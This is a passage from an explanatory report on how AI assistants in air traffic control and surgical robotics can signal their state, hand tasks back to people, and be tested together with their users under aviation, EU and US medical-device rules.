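The signal that the assistant is still working has to come from the part of the software that does the analysis. If the display program draws a spinning icon by itself, the icon will keep spinning after the analysis has crashed. A better design sends a new number with every result and greys out the assistant's output when the number stops changing. In *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (2026), a robot operating on a live pig stopped reporting its state for 3.7 minutes, and the team had to restart the software. People would probably notice a stall that long, but they could easily miss one that lasts two seconds.

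The age of the data reveals a system that is running on old information. The resulting error in position is easy to estimate:

position error = speed × age of data

A cruising airliner moves two nautical miles in 15 seconds. Two flying head-on are therefore four miles closer than 15-second-old positions show, which is most of the 5-mile minimum separation. The display could show the age of the position data only when it starts to matter, and the software could stop giving advice once the data reaches a set age. Similarly, Fan and colleagues' robot stops lowering its instrument if its latest analysis is out of date.

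An independent monitor checks the assistant's work by another method. Huang and colleagues' monitor learned from successful runs how the camera view should change after each command, and it raises an alarm when the actual view differs too much. They set the threshold at the largest difference seen in 19 successful runs. If the next successful run is like those 19, it has at most a one in 20 chance of scoring higher than all of them and triggering a false alarm.

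With a camera near the instrument's tip, the monitor detected 95.6% of 320 failed runs and raised false alarms in two of 80 successful ones. It detected only 46.2% of failures with a fixed camera farther away. Keyhole surgery normally relies on a camera separate from the instruments, so the higher rate may not apply there. The monitor also detected 98.7% of the failures that the researchers had caused but only 87.8% of those that arose on their own, and the lower rate is the better guide to real use.

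The average delay between the start of a failure and the alarm was 0.98 seconds. Fan and colleagues' robot moves its cautery hook at 1 millimetre a second while treating a wound, so the hook would travel about a millimetre in that time. Yee and colleagues' robot can move at 50 millimetres a second, so it could travel about 5 centimetres. A monitor that is fast enough for one robot could be far too slow for another.

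Huang and colleagues' monitor is only partly independent of the robot's control software, because both use the same cameras and image-processing network. A fault in the cameras or the network could affect both programs. The researchers suggest that a simple dedicated check may be enough to detect a frozen camera. Such a check would also be easier to test than a second learned system.

When an assistant states its limits, people know what it is not checking. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley argues that AI systems should show how well they can handle current and upcoming situations. A conflict detector could show a short line such as "Closed airspace not checked. Two flights without route data." The line can list only the limits that developers know about, so the radar picture or, in surgery, the plain video should also stay in view. If the software crops the video to the duct,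 the surgeon can't notice blood at the edge of the full picture.

### How long a handback takes

When an assistant does recognise that it can't continue, it has to return the task early enough for someone to take over. The basic condition is:

time to notice + time to rebuild the picture + time to decide + time to act < time until harm

Suppose a future assistant has authority to resolve conflicts between aircraft and hands one back to the controller. She takes 5 seconds to notice, 20 to work out where the aircraft are going, and 10 to choose a turn. Giving the instruction and hearing the readback takes another 10, and the aircraft needs 20 to move far enough. The total is 65 seconds, so a handback 60 seconds before the loss of separation comes too late even if she makes no mistakes. These times are invented. Designers should allow for slow responses, because allowing only the typical time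 would leave too little in roughly half of all handbacks.

Measured takeover times depend heavily on what researchers count as taking over. In driving simulators, people typically have their hands back on the wheel within a few seconds of a request, but they can need half a minute or more to steer as steadily as before. Timing only the first movement makes a takeover look much quicker than it is. The captain at Nagoya had been supervising the approach, but he still had only 23 seconds between taking the controls and the stall.

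Neither case gives a figure that designers could copy for a control room. A driver controls one vehicle directly, while a controller may have fifteen flights and must act through their pilots. Drivers in a simulator also usually expect a request to take over before long, but a controller might go months without one. The study of tower controllers cited after the Washington collision is closer to the controller's job, but it measured how long people took to notice abnormal events by themselves, and a clear handback message should shorten that time.

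In surgery, a robot can finish an action before the surgeon has time to take over. In Yee and colleagues' study, the surgeon was allowed to take over at any moment, but the robot applied cutting current for only 3.0 to 4.6 seconds in each completed operation. A surgeon who needed 5 seconds to understand a problem and respond would be too late. When a cut is this short, the surgeon has to decide whether to allow it before it begins.

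### What the message must contain

The handback message should tell the person enough that they don't have to reconstruct the whole situation. It should state which task the assistant is returning and why, how much time remains, what the assistant has already done, and what will happen if nobody acts. For example, a controller's screen might show: "Flight 12 returned to you: no safe turn found. Conflict with Flight 30 in 3 minutes. Descent to 34,000 feet sent, no readback. No further instructions will follow."

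When the assistant hands work back, it should report what it has already done, which is the information designers could most easily forget to include. At Nagoya, the report would have included the position of the stabiliser. A surgeon who takes over from a robot needs to know whether its grasper is still holding tissue and whether the cutting current is on.

### How surgical robots return control

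Surgeons have little routine experience of such handbacks. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, most commercial surgical robots still have no autonomy. Nagy and Haidegger (2022), in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, point out that a robot's reaction time becomes important at level 3 autonomy and above. At those levels, the robot must recognise an unexpected event and either solve it or ask the surgeon to take over.

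Experimental robots mostly ask for approval beforehand and stop when something goes wrong. In Fan and colleagues' system, a human supervisor confirms the outline of the wound before the robot starts. If the robot loses track of its instruments while lining them up, it pauses for up to three seconds or moves slightly to try to see them again, and stops if it still can't. A person controls the cautery current with a pedal throughout. This keeps the most dangerous step under human control but requires good timing. In one of seven wounds, the hook scarred tissue as it left the cut, partly because of when the operator pressed the pedal.

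Yee and colleagues also checked the handover from surgeon to robot. Before each attempt, the surgeon compared the instruments' starting positions with those in the training data. The robot completed three of four operations, although in two of them only four of the six measurements were within the usual range. In the fourth operation, one arm started in an awkward position, and a separate safety program stopped it before the learned software could act. The surgeon finished by hand, and all four rabbits survived the week of observation.

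Some surgical robots try to recover from errors without handing control back to the surgeon. *SRT-H* (2025) describes a system whose high-level planner sends corrective instructions when the software that moves the instruments makes an error. The system completed its part of a gallbladder removal on all eight organs tested outside the body, with no human intervention. Healthcare in Europe's *Robot performs realistic surgery without human help* adds that it could respond to spoken commands from the team. Eight successes are statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 30%, and they don't show how well a surgeon could take over after a failure.

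Teams can also agree in advance when to stop using a robot. Before operating on pigs, the surgeons in *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026), who controlled the robots themselves, set three conditions for stopping: an unstable animal, too poor a view or too little space to continue safely, or a technical limit of the robot. With a list like this, the surgeon doesn't have to decide under pressure whether a problem is serious enough to stop.

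Handing work back to a person doesn't always improve the result. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), people supervised a robot as it explored an area and could intervene. Experienced operators helped it cover the most ground, but some novices made its performance worse. In one of the four scenarios, the robot did better alone. An assistant that asks for help whenever it is slightly unsure may therefore gain little, especially if the person has no better information.

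### Abrupt, announced or gradual

An abrupt handback returns the task at once and gives the person no time to prepare, so it makes sense only when the assistant can't safely continue even for a few seconds. An announced handback gives notice while the assistant keeps working, so the controller can finish a readback and look at the traffic before taking over. This should be the default whenever the assistant can foresee its limit, for example when a flight is approaching an area for which the assistant has no data.

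A gradual handback returns the work in parts. This suits a controller's assistant, which can return one flight at a time, starting with the most urgent. It works much less well for a single instrument, because if a surgeon and a robot both partly control the same grasper, it may be unclear which of them caused a movement.

Whichever method the assistant uses, it should keep the task until the person accepts it, just as a pilot keeps flying until the other pilot says "I have control". If the person doesn't accept, the assistant should repeat the request more noticeably and then call someone else. The first request must come early enough to give that second person all the time they need. If the assistant waits 15 seconds for the controller and a colleague then needs 75 seconds, it must make the first request at least 90 seconds before the loss of separation.

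The assistant also needs a safe way to wait. A surgical robot can usually switch off its cutting current and hold still, but it should not automatically open its grasper, which might be closing a bleeding vessel. Aircraft can't hold still, so an assistant that separates them would need a fallback prepared in advance, such as clearances that keep them apart without further instructions. The fallback has to work without the failed part of the software.

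## How these interfaces are tested and regulated

Developers usually report how often an assistant is right, but safety also depends on what people do with its advice. Suppose conflict adviser A makes good proposals 95% of the time, and its display leads controllers to follow 80% of the bad ones. Adviser B makes good proposals only 92% of the time, but its display helps controllers catch three bad ones in four. If they accept every good proposal, then:

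share of cases that go wrong = share of proposals that are bad × share of bad proposals followed

The result is 0.05 × 0.80 = 4% for A and 0.08 × 0.25 = 2% for B. B is safer even though it is less accurate, but A would have scored better in a test of the software alone.

### Testing people and software together

In a joint test, professionals do their job with the assistant, and researchers measure the combined result. Participants should be licensed and do the whole job, including the radio. They should also handle some traffic without the assistant, so researchers can tell whether it helped. The cases must include good, middling and badly wrong advice, because an average can hide serious harm, as the nurse experiment showed.

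Such a test of a conflict adviser could run in Project Bluebird's simulator. According to *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026), controllers and AI agents can work in it at the same time. Each controller might do one session alone and one with the adviser, with the order varied between controllers. Half the controllers would use a plain display and half the display under test. Most of the adviser's proposals would be good, a few would keep aircraft apart only if the wind didn't change, and one would be badly wrong.

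| Message | What the researchers stage | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| State | The adviser stops receiving data for one flight | Time until the controller notices; whether she can name the flights it is checking when the simulation pauses |
| Uncertainty | Good and bad proposals, some of the bad ones shown with high confidence | Share of good proposals accepted and of bad ones rejected, at each level of confidence |
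| Need for attention | An alert during a readback, and a conflict with no alert | Time from alert to a correct instruction; readback mistakes missed; unalerted conflicts found |

Instructors would also grade every session for losses of separation and unsafe clearances, without knowing which display the controller had.

Planting only one bad proposal per controller keeps the test realistic but means it needs many controllers. If half the controllers followed the bad proposal with the plain display and a quarter did with the new one, researchers would need about 58 controllers per display to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The total of 116 is more than three times as many as took part in MAHALO. Planting more errors would reduce the number needed but would also make the controllers more wary. A better compromise would be to bring the same controllers back on several days.

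### A checklist for designers

A design team can find many faults before it recruits controllers to test an interface. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, 2025) lists 165 requirements, phrased as questions, in eight areas from roles and responsibilities to training. Fifty-one of them overlap with guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

Several questions concern state, uncertainty or attention. If the AI unexpectedly hands back control, does the person have enough information to take over safely? Can the user request uncertainty estimates for the AI's advice? Can the user tell when the problem behind an alert is over, or when her actions are not solving it? The last question is valuable because designers can easily focus on getting an alert noticed and forget what the controller needs afterwards. Providing uncertainty estimates only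 on request is not enough, for the same reason that a "Why?" button is not enough for showing relevant aircraft.

Kirwan tried the questions on three prototypes from HAIKU, a European research project, usually spending a day with each design team. FOCUS helps a lone pilot recover from a shock, such as a lightning strike, by highlighting the instrument to look at next. The review of FOCUS raised 27 issues, including how to show whether the support was on and whether it might interfere with other alerts in an emergency. COMBI suggests up to three airports when a flight has to divert. ISA proposes an order for aircraft using a single runway, and implements it itself if the tower controller does not respond within a short time.

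Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues (2024) describe problems found in a checklist review of ISA in *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*. Some participants in the first trial missed the arrows that marked each change in the runway order. The team also noted that if the connection between ISA and the screen failed, the old order would stay on display with nothing to show that it was out of date, so they concluded that controllers must always be able to see the state of the connection. They also recommended adding a short briefing on ISA to the shift handover checklist.

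The method's weakness is that design teams help judge their own work. One question is whether people trust the AI without over-trusting it. The recorded answer was yes, because the pilots and controllers knew they were using prototypes. They would not have that reason for caution with a certified product, and nobody had taught them to recognise faulty behaviour. Another recorded answer was that users noticed the AI's errors, but these were usually database errors that happened to occur, which may be easier to spot than a plausible but dangerous proposal.

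### An exam for AI controllers

Project Bluebird tested its agents, Hawk and Falcon, with an exam from NATS's five-month basic course for human controllers, whose objectives derive from UK regulations. Developers could practise on about 30 exercises, but NATS kept its examination exercises hidden, as it does for trainees. Instructors graded each skill on a four-point scale and wrote reports, and a certified assessor used the grades and reports to decide whether the agent was satisfactory.

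Carvell and colleagues also checked whether instructors agreed in their grading. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 runs, some by trainees and some by agents. The average correlation between two instructors' rankings was 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement. That is closer to moderate agreement, although Carvell and colleagues call it strong, so a joint test should use several graders. The instructors were about as consistent when grading agents as people.

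The agents' exam covered four of the six skills assessed in the basic course: safety, controlling, planning and coordination. It left out communication and human factors, and the agents sent their instructions directly to the simulator. Passing therefore does not show that a controller can supervise an agent. Procter and colleagues studied the agents' displays separately, and nobody has yet combined the two kinds of test. The exam is a research method and does not license agents, although the team plans to discuss formal assurance with the regulator.

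*Joint Cognitive Human Machine Systems* (2024), non-binding guidance from the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA), sets out nine principles, three of them specific to AI. It includes questions about whether the technology gives controllers enough control and how the project will deal with surprises. Before a system goes live, testers should gradually raise the difficulty to the system's limit, with heavy workload and bad weather. IFATCA also warns that users "will not always tell you the full story", so interviews need support from observation and simulation. The federation has an interest in keeping controllers in charge, but this advice is sound.

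### European aviation rules

European aviation has no binding rules specific to AI yet, though its general safety rules apply. Kirwan notes that EASA has a certification standard for cockpit controls and displays, while air traffic management has comparable guidance but no such standard.

EASA's guidance classifies AI by how it shares work with people. At level 1, it assists them. At level 2A (cooperation), it follows a fixed division of tasks and reports what it has done. At level 2B (collaboration), the person and the system can reassign tasks as they go, which makes communication essential. People can still override the system's decisions at level 3A but not at 3B (Van Droogenbroeck, Rankova and colleagues, 2025, *Human-AI Teaming*). These levels do not settle every question about authority. For example, Kirwan places ISA at 2A, even though it acts when the controller stays silent.

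In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which cover human factors as well as software assurance and ethics. Public comments closed in March 2026. EASA had not yet responded to them as of 10 September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA also proposed a new edition of its guidance, which extends to level 3.

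In a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) writes that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough and that the person also needs a workable role, including training, alerts, and ways to override the system and recover. It suggests that authorities ask whether that role is realistic in abnormal operations. The paper gives no figures, so a designer would still have to decide, for example, how many seconds a controller gets to veto a takeover.

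### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is binding law, but its duties do not apply yet. The EU has postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Under Article 14, providers must design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The system must also help them stay aware of automation bias, which Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues describe as favouring a system's suggestions and using them instead of searching for information oneself.

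The article leaves most of the interface to the designer. It does not require a confidence display, limit false alarms or say how quickly a person must be able to intervene. It also does not expressly require a trial showing that users resist bad advice. A provider might try to address automation bias with a warning in the training material, but training did not fully protect the physicians in the Pakistani trial from it.

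Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to aviation only indirectly. Article 108 amends aviation law so that new rules on AI safety components must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. EASA presents its proposal as a response to those requirements. The Act does not ban large language models from safety-critical systems, although Kirwan writes that it does.

### US rules for medical devices

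US regulations require makers of many medical devices to check that the design meets users' needs, but most of the detail on how to test the interface is in guidance that makers don't have to follow. The FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors recommends having at least 15 representative users from each user group try the finished design on critical tasks, meaning those where a mistake could cause serious harm.

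Testing an interface with 15 people is enough to find common problems but not rare ones. If a confusing label misleads one surgeon in ten, the chance that it misleads at least one of 15 participants is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or about 79%. If it misleads one in a hundred, the chance is 14%.

A 2016 US law exempts some decision-support software from device regulation. The exemption depends partly on whether professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software. It does not cover software that analyses medical images or signals, so a duct overlay or a blood pressure index would not qualify, but a program that suggests diagnoses from written notes might. The FDA's guidance explains how the agency interprets the law but does not bind developers.

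The exemption depends on whether clinicians can check the reasons, not on whether they do. In the nurse experiment, having the data on the screen was not enough to ensure that they did. To find out whether clinicians check, a developer would have to run a joint test voluntarily.

### The medical alarm standard

The international standard IEC 60601-1-8 covers alarms on medical electrical equipment. The FDA and other regulators accept conformity with it as evidence of safety, so manufacturers have a strong reason to follow it even though it is not a law. It sets an alarm's priority by how bad the harm could be if nobody responds and how soon the harm could begin.

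| Possible harm | Too soon for a person to act, usually | Soon, but usually with time to act | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or irreversible injury | High | High | Medium |
| Reversible injury | High | Medium | Low |
| Minor injury or discomfort | Medium | Low | Low or no alarm |

A high-priority alarm light flashes red, and a medium-priority one flashes yellow more slowly. A low-priority light is steady yellow or blue-green. The standard also specifies how alarm sounds should differ by priority, and requires equipment to show when someone has paused or switched off an alarm.

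A warning that a clip is about to close on the main bile duct would have high priority, whether or not surgeons could repair the injury. The designer would still have to choose the threshold for triggering the alarm and decide where to put a flashing red signal so that it stands out from a picture full of blood. Priority depends on the potential harm and how soon it could happen, not on how likely the alarm is to be true. The standard sets no maximum rate of false alarms, so an alarm can have the correct colour and sound and still be false nearly every time.

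### Does requiring oversight make it effective?

Critics object that a law can make a person responsible without giving that person any real chance of preventing harm. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight creates this illusion of control. The five-second veto in CODA's prototype came close to doing so. Kirwan adds that, after an accident, a court could ask a controller why she followed bad advice or, if she had rejected the advice, why she did so.

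Imperfect oversight can still prevent some harm, as it probably did in the lung pathology trial, but it offers less protection when an assistant misses a problem and gives no alert.

Gaube and colleagues accept the criticism and propose to judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They describe three levels, from least to most demanding: people take over when the AI fails, people detect its errors, and people and AI together do better than either alone. They also recommend dividing the work. For example, a radiologist might correct one report, while developers check whether accuracy is declining across many patients and a compliance officer can order retraining.

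This division is sensible because no surgeon could notice a small decline in an overlay's accuracy from her own operations. However, it does not help the patient being operated on, and the proposal includes a template and worked examples but no evidence that organisations using it have fewer accidents. For decisions made in seconds, a joint test is more convincing. If controllers given bad advice lose separation more often than controllers with no adviser, having a controller present is not an adequate safeguard against bad advice. The provider should then improve the interface and retest it, or restrict the adviser to tasks where its mistakes do less harm.
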